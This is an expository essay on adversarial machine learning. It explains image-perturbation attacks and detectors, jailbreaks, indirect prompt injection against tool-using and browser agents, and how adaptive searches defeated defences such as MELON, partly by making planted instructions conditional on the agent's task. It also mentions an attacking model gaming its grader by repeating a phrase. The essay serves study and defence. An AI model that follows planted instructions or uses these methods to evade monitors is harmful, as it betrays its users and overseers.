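# Adaptive and transferred attacks on machine-learning defences

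## Detectors, defended models and the attacks on them

Spam filters, malware scanners and image classifiers all face people who would profit from a wrong answer. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and some users look for ways round the refusal. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of the defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a history of defences that were tested against fairly weak attackers, published, and then broken by stronger attacks.

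Much of that record depends on who carried out the attacks. In a transferred attack, the attacker works out an attack on one model and uses it on another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the method to defeat the particular defence in place. A defence can stop nearly every transferred attack and still fail against an adaptive one.

### The loss and its gradient

A classifier takes an input, such as the grid of numbers that makes up a picture, scores each possible label, and returns the label with the highest score. Training uses a measure of error called the loss, written $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is low when a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a high probability on input $x$, and high when it does not. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and uses it to adjust the parameters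 so that the loss falls.

An attacker can run the same calculation on the input. The parameters now stay fixed, and the gradient has one entry per pixel: how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

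$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up where its entry in the loss gradient is positive and down where it is negative. To a first approximation, no other change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel would raise the loss more.

Changes this small can matter because their effects add up across pixels. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. With $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the shift is $196m$. Random noise of the same size raises the total at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels. If the weights are of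 similar size, noise typically shifts the total by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or $7m$, which is 28 times smaller than the worst-case shift.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. On the altered digits, which a person can still read, its error rate was 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but they argue that such networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Deep networks can also cope well with random noise yet have no resistance to changes designed to fool them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that networks still labelled about half the digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Optimised changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

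### Detectors and their thresholds

Some defences make the classifier itself harder to fool, for example by training it on altered images with their correct labels. Others leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which tries to spot altered images before the classifier acts on them. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction. A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. A defended system is the model together with its detector, filter or special training.

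Someone has to choose the threshold. A lenient one lets attacks through; a strict one catches more of them but also flags more innocent inputs. Engineers often plot the share of attacks caught against the share of innocent inputs flagged, for every possible threshold, and call the result a receiver operating characteristic curve. A catch rate on its own is one coordinate of a point on that curve. (A detector that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%.)

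A detector can flag too many ordinary images to be usable in a service, however many attacks it catches. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt a number of published detectors and tested some of them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. One approach had to flag 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of attacks. The best version they could train of another detector caught 81% of attacks and flagged 28% of ordinary images. If 100 in every 10,000 images were attacks, the second detector would flag 81 attacks and 2,772 ordinary photographs, so fewer than 3 in 100 alarms would be real.

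The threshold also affects the attacker's best strategy. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) considers a malware detector that flags any file $x$ with a score $g(x)$ at or above zero. An attacker could stop as soon as the score falls below zero, but the operator could then catch the file by lowering the threshold slightly. It is better for the attacker to minimise $g(x)$ while keeping $x$ within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original file. This is the same method as the image attack, with a different quantity to optimise. A detector is a classifier with two labels, and if its score varies smoothly with the input, it has a gradient that an attacker with access to the detector can follow.

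### Three attacks, one kind of search

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration is usually tiny. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, very close to a real one, that makes the network give the wrong output. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, altered photographs of various things by amounts that are hard to see, and the image classifier AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich.

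A jailbreak is an attack in which a user tries to get a language model to produce output that its developer or operator has forbidden. For example, an operator might set up a homework helper to give hints but never the final answer. A pupil who rewords the question until the helper gives the answer has jailbroken it.

Prompt injection exploits the way applications assemble their prompts. An application joins the designer's instructions to text from a less trustworthy source, and the model receives both as one stream. Suppose an assistant summarises restaurant reviews, and one review contains an instruction to end the summary with a limerick. The injection has worked if the limerick appears. Vassilev and colleagues call this the indirect form, because the attacker controls a document that the system reads and doesn't need to interact with the system directly. A single piece of text can be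 both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, since "jailbreak" refers to the attacker's goal and "prompt injection" to the method.

In each case, an attacker searches the possible inputs for one that achieves a goal and gets past any defences. For the photographs, the goal is the label "ostrich", and there may be a detector of altered images to get past. The pupil wants the answer printed and must get past the helper's training and perhaps an output filter. The reviewer wants the model to act on the planted sentence, which a scanner for planted instructions might catch first.

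Attacks on images and text differ in what they can change and how they search. An attacker can change a pixel by a hundredth, and so can follow the gradient in small steps, but words cannot be changed by such small amounts. Vassilev and colleagues list several ways of searching text. Some methods use gradients or random trials to find wording that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Others use one language model to propose attempts and a second to judge the results, and people also search by hand.

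The limits on an attacker also vary with the domain. An image attack usually has to stay within a set distance of the original image. Someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content to the file but cannot safely remove any, as Biggio and colleagues point out. A jailbreak need not resemble any earlier text, so the main limit may be the number of attempts. These limits are all part of the attack budget, which covers the queries, computation, time and changes to the input that an attacker is allowed.

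### Access, surrogates and success rates

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers or scores. The literature calls the many cases in between grey-box. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that a black-box attacker can still know a good deal about the model, although some papers describe black-box attacks as needing no knowledge. For example, an attacker who knows that a network classifies pictures of animals also knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

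Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot see the target model but can collect similar data, for example by gathering spam and legitimate mail from another source. The attacker trains a stand-in model, called a surrogate, on those data, ideally using the target's own answers as labels, and attacks it with full white-box access. Whether the attack also works on the real target is an empirical question.

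An attacker's access to a model does not determine which defences the attack targets. An attack that ignores the detector used alongside a classifier is oblivious, even if the attacker knows every parameter of the classifier.

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, which can be calculated per attempt or per request. If an attacker tries a hundred wordings of each of ten forbidden requests, and exactly one wording of each request works, the attack succeeds on 1% of attempts and 100% of requests. The per-request rate matters more to the operator of a system that allows unlimited retries, while the per-attempt rate may be more relevant if a single failed attempt gets an account closed.

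### From spam filters to language models

These ideas are older than deep learning and came from work on email spam. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assume that the data do not change in response to the data miner. Spam does change, and a filter's performance can fall quickly once it is in service, because senders learn to defeat it. They misspelled words that filters associated with spam and padded messages with words typical of legitimate mail, a trick that Lowd and Meek studied in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005).

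According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek showed that adding random or merely common words to spam did not work against a naive Bayesian filter, which weighs each word by how often it appears in spam and in ordinary mail. Most dictionary words are rare in real correspondence, so they do little to make a message look legitimate. A sender who knows which words carry the most weight can do much better. Biggio and Roli describe attacks on linear filters that changed those words first, to keep the number of changes small and the message readable. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly and studied how an attacker could learn enough about it to attack it. Meanwhile, spammers moved their text into images, then added noise to the images when filters began to extract the text.

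Many researchers once hoped that more complex, nonlinear classifiers would stop such attacks. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files and got only 0.025% of the files past it. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli instead argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. That same year Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, easily evaded nonlinear detectors by following their gradients directly, so the 0.025% success rate was due at least as much to the weak attack as to the detector.

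Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks in 2013, apparently by accident. According to Biggio and Roli, the group was trying to find out what a network had learned by searching for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected objects or backgrounds to transform visibly, but could barely see any change. Interest then grew quickly, and by late 2017 Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures and related questions from the previous two years.

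Language models became targets in 2022 and 2023, as chatbots trained to refuse some requests reached the public and developers began to connect models to web pages and documents. Attackers quickly adopted methods from earlier work, including the surrogate attack on malware detectors. Vassilev and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which attackers optimised text on models with publicly downloadable parameters, then used it against commercial systems that they could reach only through an interface.

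Carlini and Wagner report that a detector caught 98% of adversarial images of handwritten digits, but they had built those attacks against the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the detector can build different attacks to evade it, and the 98% figure doesn't measure how many of those the detector would catch. An operator could easily misread the figure as meaning that only two attacks in a hundred will get through.

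## Fixed, transferred and adaptive attackers told apart

The usual labels for attackers are a poor guide to what an attacker can do, partly because researchers define the labels differently. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses "black-box" for an attacker who cannot query the target at all, while *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses it for one who can send the target any input and read the result. It is clearer to describe an attacker by their knowledge of the defence, the feedback they get from each attempt, their objective and their budget.

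### Knowledge, feedback, objective and budget

An attacker's knowledge of a model can range from nothing, to its general design, to every parameter. Demontis and colleagues divide this knowledge into the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters, and the same list works for a detector. An attacker can know some of these without the others. For instance, a published paper usually describes the algorithm but may not include the parameters.

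Feedback is what the attacker learns from each attempt. An attacker with no feedback can't find out whether an attack works. A yes-or-no answer shows whether the attempt worked, a score shows how close it came, and a gradient shows which small change would help most. A language model's reply is also feedback, and it often reveals much more than a yes or no.

An attacker's knowledge of a defence is easy to confuse with feedback from it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which tests attacks on language models that grade text, lists the two as separate extensions of its tests. One attacker knows the filtering rules and optimises against them, and the other reads each reply before writing the next message.

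The objective is the quantity that an attack raises or lowers as a stand-in for the attacker's goal. If it represents that goal poorly, the attack can fail even when the attacker knows everything about the defence. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that runs a classifier 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and flags an image if the answers vary too much. They knew every parameter and combined the classifier's scores and the detector's score in one objective, yet the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The detector's score was badly scaled, so no fixed weighting could balance it against the need to keep the image close to the original. They had to build the objective differently to beat the detector.

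Query budgets differ enormously. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known attack that uses gradients to choose words, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 word fragments. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, allow their attacker ten queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines a defence against people who train a copy of a model on its outputs. In that study, changing only the number of queries, or letting the attacker write the start of the model's reply, changed the results and sometimes the overall conclusion.

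Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation because they ask whether anyone can break a defence, not how much effort it takes. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure in the way a good cipher is. An operator who closes accounts after a few failed attempts may reasonably care how much effort an attack requires.

### Three levels of knowledge

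Carlini and Wagner sort attackers by three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, so it makes an oblivious attack. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detection scheme and all its parameters, and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

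There is a natural order for testing them. If a zero-knowledge attack works, a limited-knowledge attacker can simply run it. If a perfect-knowledge attack fails, there is little reason to expect an attacker with less information to succeed. So the limited-knowledge test is only worth running when the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has worked. (This assumes that the perfect-knowledge attacker chose a good objective, which the 60% above shows is not guaranteed.)

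An attack can be both adaptive and transferred. The limited-knowledge attacker has no white-box access to the target. Its surrogate is a copy of the whole defended system, trained on other data. The attack is adaptive because its objective includes the defence, and transferred because it is developed on the surrogate and then used against the target.

Zhang and colleagues use no gradients at all. They study attacks on web agents, language models that operate a browser for a user, in which planted pop-ups lure the agent into actions such as downloading a malicious file. Their adaptive attacker knows what a defence takes as input and how it decides, but has no access to its parameters. Against a browser agent protected by SnapGuard, a defence that inspects screenshots, a fixed set of pages achieved the attacker's aim in 15.9% of runs. The attacker then used SnapGuard's reports and measurements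 to revise each page in up to ten rounds, and the rate rose to 80.6%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's original alarms had come from a check on the page's visual complexity, which the attacker could alter by changing the background.

### One loop, four ways of searching

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them, selects the promising ones, updates the candidates or the method of producing them, and repeats. Gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human effort all fit this pattern.

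| Method | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Use gradients to find word fragments that should help if swapped in | Compute the model's loss on the desired reply | Keep the best swaps | Edit the text and repeat |
| Reinforcement learning | Have a language model write a candidate | Compute a reward from the target's behaviour | Favour high rewards | Adjust the writing model's parameters |
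| Search | Have a language model rewrite earlier candidates | Have another model grade the outcome from 1 to 10 | Keep a varied pool of strong candidates | Show the writing model a sample of the pool with its grades |
| Human | Write or edit text by hand | Watch what the system does | Pick the promising attempts | Rethink the approach |

In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model had five attempts per session and 32 sessions for each case. The search attack produced eight candidates at a time and used at most 800 queries. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

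The kind of attack depends mostly on where the scores come from. Scores from the undefended model produce an oblivious attack, and scores from a surrogate produce a transferred one. If the scores reflect both the model and the defence, the loop favours inputs that get past both. In a fixed attack, nobody runs the loop during the test, although someone may have run it earlier against another system.

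A score that records only success or failure is a poor guide for an attacker's search. If every early candidate fails, they all get the same score, so the attacker can't tell which to build on and the search becomes random. This is why Nasr and colleagues have a second language model grade the target's output. That grade only approximates success, however. In one reinforcement-learning run, the attacking model raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which exploited a known tendency of language models and revealed nothing useful about the defence.

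### MELON, with and without its design

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defends tool-using agents against prompt injection. It relies on the idea that a hijacked agent will do much the same thing whatever the user asked for.

At each step, MELON runs the agent twice. The original run has the user's task and everything the agent's tools have returned so far. The masked run has the same tool results, but replaces the user's task with a neutral instruction to summarise them and follow any instructions they contain. MELON then turns each tool call from the two runs into a vector and measures how similar the vectors are. If a call in the original run has a similarity above 0.8 to any call made so far in the masked run, MELON stops the agent before it acts. Earlier masked calls count because, in the original run, the agent may do the user's task first and the planted one later.

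Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare some restaurants, and one review contains a planted instruction to book a table. If the injection works, both the masked and unmasked runs try to make the booking, and the match raises an alarm. If the reviews contain no injection, the masked run should call no tools, so there is nothing to match.

Zhu and colleagues tested the defence MELON against four fixed attack templates on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 629 attack cases in settings such as banking and travel. On average, the attacks succeeded in 0.24% of cases with GPT-4o and 1.27% with Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 16.06% and 28.50% without a defence.

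Nasr and colleagues tried three attackers against MELON on 80 cases from AgentDojo, using the same Llama model. A fixed template succeeded in 23% of cases, which is not directly comparable with the 1.27% because the selection of cases was different. Their search, with feedback from the defended agent but no information about MELON's design, reached 76%. When they gave the search the MELON paper and implementation, it reached 95%, against 100% with no defence. Neither version of the search used the model's parameters or gradients.

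Most of the rise came from searching with feedback. The search without the design kept candidates that worked, and some of these happened to trigger the tool call in the original run but not in the masked one. When the attacking model was given the design, it soon produced this difference deliberately, by making the planted instruction conditional on which task the agent was doing. This added 19 points, or about 15 of the 80 cases. The search varies a lot from run to run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

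Fixed attacks can also reveal what a defence does not check. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 fixed attacks that had got past MELON and found that 73% had achieved their aim through the agent's written reply, which MELON does not check because it compares only tool calls.

### Four hard cases

Consider a standard attack algorithm that someone runs unchanged on a defended system. Grosse and colleagues had trained a digit classifier with an eleventh label, meaning "adversarial", and Carlini and Wagner ran their existing attack directly on it. For an original image $x$ and a target label $t$, the attack looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

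$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's score for label $i$. The left-hand term keeps the change small, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The right-hand term falls as the target label pulls ahead of its closest rival, until the lead reaches $\kappa$. Since "adversarial" is now one of the rivals, any image that wins for the target label has also evaded detection. The algorithm is the same as before, but by pointing it at the protected network Carlini and Wagner put the detector into the objective. That makes the attack adaptive. It succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average than the unprotected network required.

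This does not work when the defence is a separate filter. GCG makes a model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and that likelihood is the same whether or not a filter checks the reply afterwards. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers often run GCG and similar attacks without adapting them to the defence. But their own gradient attack on a defence that adds a protective prompt followed the published GCG recipe and succeeded 96% of the time. The protective prompt is part of the model's input, so it already affects the model's loss.

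Some attackers know a defence's design but cannot test their attacks against it. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, tried this kind of attack on their own defence, which limits an agent's actions according to the user's request and records of similar tasks. They wrote a single prompt tailored to the defence and never revised it. It succeeded in 0.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% for the benchmark's fixed attacks. Two automated attacks that used both the design and feedback, with up to 200 runs per task, succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of cases.

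The tailored prompt was adaptive, since Du and colleagues wrote it to defeat this particular defence, but it was weak. With no defence in place, it worked in only 9.0% of cases, compared with 42.3% for the fixed attacks, which their creators had already refined on a surrogate agent. The 0.6% is therefore poor evidence of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker who gets no feedback, because a better prompt might have done much more with the same information.

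The reverse can happen too, when people query a defended system without knowing that it has a defence. Nasr and colleagues did not tell the participants in their competition that defences might be running. The participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls and whether each attempt had worked, and they got 69 injections past MELON. Their attacks were not oblivious, because the feedback came from the defended system, but strictly they were not adaptive either, because nobody had changed anything with MELON in mind. The same is true of the search that reached 76%. Keeping the attempts that work can achieve much of what understanding why they work would achieve, so a report that only calls such an attack "non-adaptive" will mislead its readers.

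The last case is a person who rewords a request after each refusal. Working through a prepared list of twenty wordings, whatever the replies, is a fixed attack with twenty attempts. A person who notices that a particular word triggers refusals and drops it is carrying out the four-step loop by hand. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) models this kind of attacker as a learner whose uncertainty about hidden features of the system falls with each exchange. If the defender can limit the information revealed per unit of budget to at most $\eta$, an attacker with budget $B$ learns at most $\eta B$. A refusal that includes reasons presumably reveals more than one that doesn't.

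### Kerckhoffs's principle and secret parameters

Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy could capture it without causing trouble. He was referring to the tables, code books and machines, not the key. Too many people had to handle this equipment, and an army could lose some of it in any battle. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version, which is that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public.

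Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a test of a machine-learning defence should give the attacker the method, including how the defence makes its decisions. It doesn't imply that the attacker should also have the parameters, because Kerckhoffs allowed a secret key, and a defender could argue that a detector's parameters are its key.

The argument holds only if the parameters behave like a key. Someone who knows a good cipher but has the wrong key can read nothing. Carlini and Wagner found in their limited-knowledge test that keeping the parameters secret gave Grosse and colleagues' defence almost no protection. They split the digit images in half and trained a network with the defence on each half, so the two networks had the same design but different parameters. Attacks built on one network fooled the other 98% of the time, the same rate as between two unprotected networks, and the changes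 to the images were only 4% larger.

Petitcolas draws the general lesson from Kerckhoffs that any secret, including a key, is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Replacing a detector's parameters takes a new training run, and in the digit experiment the old attacks would probably have worked on the new parameters too.

MELON's neutral instruction is more like a key that an operator could change for every run, since Zhu and colleagues found that MELON worked about as well when the masked run used a translation or grammar-check instruction. Changing the instruction might stop planted text that refers to the summary task, but it would not stop text that refers to the user's own task. Nasr and colleagues' search produced both kinds.

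Keeping parameters secret can still be useful, because an attacker without them can't compute the target's gradients and must query the target or build a surrogate model. But this protection depends on the attacker having limited resources, and testers should state that assumption.

### Who moves last

Nasr and colleagues' title refers to the order in which the two sides act: the defender commits to a defence, and the attacker then studies it. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* assumes the same order, with a defender who chooses a configuration once and an attacker who keeps learning. Real defenders can also respond, and in a test whoever moves last has the advantage.

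Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages, and the attacks' success rate against the browser agent fell from 87.0% to 0%. False alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. The 87.0% was the rate for the fixed pages, so the drop to 0% does not show how the retrained detector would perform against a new search for attacks.

Du and colleagues found that all the automated attacks that beat their defence had altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which the defence assumes are trustworthy. They added a safeguard that restores the original descriptions, then optimised both attacks again against the improved defence. Each attack succeeded in 1.2% of cases. This result is better evidence for the repair than Zhang and colleagues' zero, because the attacker could adapt to the repair.

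Outside a test, each version of a defence is used only for a time, and neither side makes a final move. In 1883 Kerckhoffs disagreed with some authorities who were content with a cipher that would resist attack for three or four hours, since most orders soon lose their importance and the army could always change the key. He replied that many messages stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can at once read every other message in that key. He also thought it unwise to count on changing keys during a long campaign. A defender who plans to patch has the same problem, because attackers can reuse a working attack on every copy of the system until it is patched.

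## Why an attack aimed at another model is usually weaker

An attacker would probably do better to optimise against the target directly than against a different system. Two of the argument's four premises are true by definition, and the other two depend on the models and the attacker.

### The premises

Let $F(x)$ measure how well an input $x$ works as an attack on the defended system, for example by the system's loss on $x$. Let $\hat F(x)$ be the same measure for the surrogate. The attacker may use any input from an allowed set, such as all images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original.

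1. The best allowed input against the defended system, $x^*$, does at least as well against it as any other allowed input.
2. A transferred attack searches for $\hat x$, the allowed input that is best against the surrogate.
3. The two inputs differ enough that $F(\hat x)$ is well below $F(x^*)$.
4. An attacker who searches for $x^*$ finds it, or finds something nearly as good.

If all four hold, the direct attack beats the transferred one.

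The claim about the best input is true by definition. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) likewise defines a model's adversarial risk as the highest loss that any allowed change to an input can cause, averaged over inputs. No attack can exceed this figure, so every attack, direct or transferred, gives only a lower bound on it. The comparison requires that both attacks be allowed the same changes. A transferred attack that can change each pixel by 16 brightness levels may well beat a direct attack that can change it by only 4.

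A transferred attack, by definition, optimises for the surrogate. With unlimited computation, a direct attack would eventually find an input that fools the target, if one exists, but a transferred attack would find the best input for fooling the surrogate, which might have no effect on the target. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether a test's objective would converge to the true one, and many tests that use transferred attacks fail this check. Shared parameters do not guarantee transfer, so an oblivious attack can fail even though the defended system usually contains the undefended model that serves as the surrogate. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model that lost almost no accuracy to a transferred attack, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

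The two best inputs are the same if the surrogate is an exact copy of the defended system. Otherwise, whether they differ has to be tested. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measures how much the choice of surrogate matters, using a game in which the attacker picks both an attack and a surrogate. Letting the attacker choose a defended surrogate, rather than only undefended ones, increased the expected loss of accuracy 3.73-fold on CIFAR-10 and 2.15-fold on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Some of the apparent weakness of transferred attacks in earlier tests was therefore due to a poor choice of surrogate.

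The premise that the attacker's search succeeds is also empirical, and it can be false. The search may stop at a local maximum of the target's loss, or the defence may make the gradients useless. In some of Demontis and colleagues' experiments on poisoning, where the attacker corrupts a model's training data, attacks optimised on a surrogate did more damage than attacks optimised on the target itself. They suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better solution. Du and colleagues' single tailored prompt is a simpler example, because they never searched for a better one. An attacker who can test attempts can also try the transferred attack and keep whichever works better.

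The best possible direct attack is therefore at least as strong as any transferred one, but we need some geometry to work out how much stronger it is.

### The cosine formula

Demontis and colleagues estimate the difference by treating the target's loss as a straight line near the original input $x$. If $g$ is the gradient of the target's loss at $x$, a small change $\delta$ gives

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g\cdot\delta$$

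The dot product $g\cdot\delta$ multiplies each entry of the gradient by the change to the matching pixel and adds the results. This sum equals the length of $g$ times the length of $\delta$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Suppose the attacker can make a change of length $\epsilon$, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A direct attacker points the change along $g$, so the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. A transferred attacker doesn't have $g$ and uses the surrogate's gradient $\hat g$ instead. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients, the two attacks raise the target's loss by

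$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{\text{transferred}} = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

The ratio between them is $\cos\theta$. The length of $\hat g$ cancels out, because the surrogate contributes only a direction.

If $\cos\theta = 0.2$, the gradients are about 78 degrees apart. The transferred attack achieves a fifth of the direct attack's increase, and would need a change five times as long to match it. Most directions are far worse. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. In that many dimensions, the cosine between $g$ and a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018, and is as likely to be negative as positive. The transferred attack is therefore about 11 times as effective as random noise of the same size. Both comparisons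 are correct, but reporting only one can make the same attack look strong or weak.

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, so only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. If the entries of the target's gradient are all of similar size, a surrogate that matches 60% of their signs produces 20% (60% minus 40%) of the increase in the target's loss that a direct attack would, and one that matches half produces no increase.

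### Size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues propose three measures for predicting how well an attack will transfer. One is gradient size, the length of $g$. It depends only on the target and scales the effect of both kinds of attack, so a target with small gradients is harder to attack with either. They found that stronger regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps a model simple, reduced both the size of the gradients and the model's vulnerability. But the measure only works for comparing models of the same type. In their tests on handwritten digits, the classifier with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable.

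Gradient alignment, $\cos\theta$, depends on both the surrogate and the target, so it can show which of several surrogates suits a given target. An attacker without access to the target's gradient cannot calculate it, but a researcher with both models can do so quickly, without running an attack.

The formula omits the variability of the surrogate's loss. An attacker can estimate it by retraining the surrogate on different samples of the same kind of data and calculating the variance of its loss at a given input. High variance means that many peaks in the loss are accidents of a particular training sample. An attack that climbs one of those peaks may fail even against the same type of classifier trained on a different sample. Estimating the variance takes only some extra training runs and doesn't require access to the target.

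To test the measures, they trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The target and the surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attack made no queries to the target. The transferred attack came closer to the direct attack's error rate when the two models' gradients were better aligned. Simpler surrogates, with a less variable loss, produced attacks that transferred better on average, even when the surrogate had only a fifth of the training data.

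### Real angles and real success rates

Measured cosines are often below 0.2. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found an average cosine of 0.141 between two common image networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They then tried eleven other ways of training the surrogate, and the best raised the average to about 0.22.

On ImageNet, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of five networks and calls them "almost orthogonal" (nearly at right angles). The gradients are still far more closely aligned than chance would predict, since these networks typically take inputs of about 150,000 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size would have a cosine of around 0.0026.

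Transferred attacks can succeed much more often than the cosines suggest. With ResNet18 as the surrogate and VGG16 as the target, Zhang, Hu and colleagues caused errors on 42% of images by changing each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255, on 71% with 8 levels, and on 91% with 16. This is possible because the cosine describes the share of the loss increase that carries over, and an undefended network may need only a small increase before it makes a mistake. If a direct attack could raise the loss by ten times the amount needed, a transferred attack with a cosine of 0.14 would still raise it by 1.4 times that amount. A transferred attack with the same cosine would fail against a hardened target, where even the direct attack barely succeeds.

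Attacks also transfer less well when they aim for one particular wrong label instead of any wrong label. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, images optimised to get any wrong label from one network also fooled the others 61% to 95% of the time. Images optimised for a particular wrong label always got it from the surrogate, but got it from the other networks at most 4% of the time. An attack that must fool a classifier and also get past a detector has a narrower goal too, so it may transfer less well than an attack on the classifier alone.

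The straight-line approximation becomes less accurate as an attack moves away from the original input. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) studied attacks that take many small steps and found that the surrogate's and target's gradients may point in increasingly different directions after the first few. Zhang, Hu and colleagues' comparison of many surrogates against the network DenseNet121 fits this pattern. The correlation between the cosine and the success rate fell from 0.88 at 4 levels per pixel to 0.59 at 16, while the correlation between the surrogate's smoothness and the success rate rose from 0.42 to 0.70. A smooth surrogate's gradient changes slowly, so a direction that is good at the start stays good for longer.

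The cosine can predict transfer even better when the models differ in fewer ways. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares different arrangements of a single defence and calls the cosine "an almost perfect predictor" of transfer between them.

Some targets have no useful gradient. A random forest runs each input through many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests, so its output changes in jumps. Demontis and colleagues still fooled forests with attacks crafted against other models. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests that detected Android malware were much harder to fool, because those attacks changed only a few features and were unlikely to affect every tree.

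### A detector in two dimensions

The cosine formula assumes that the defended system has a single loss. A separate detector adds a second condition, because an attack must then evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. An example with two features, $x$ and $y$, shows how this limits the attacker.

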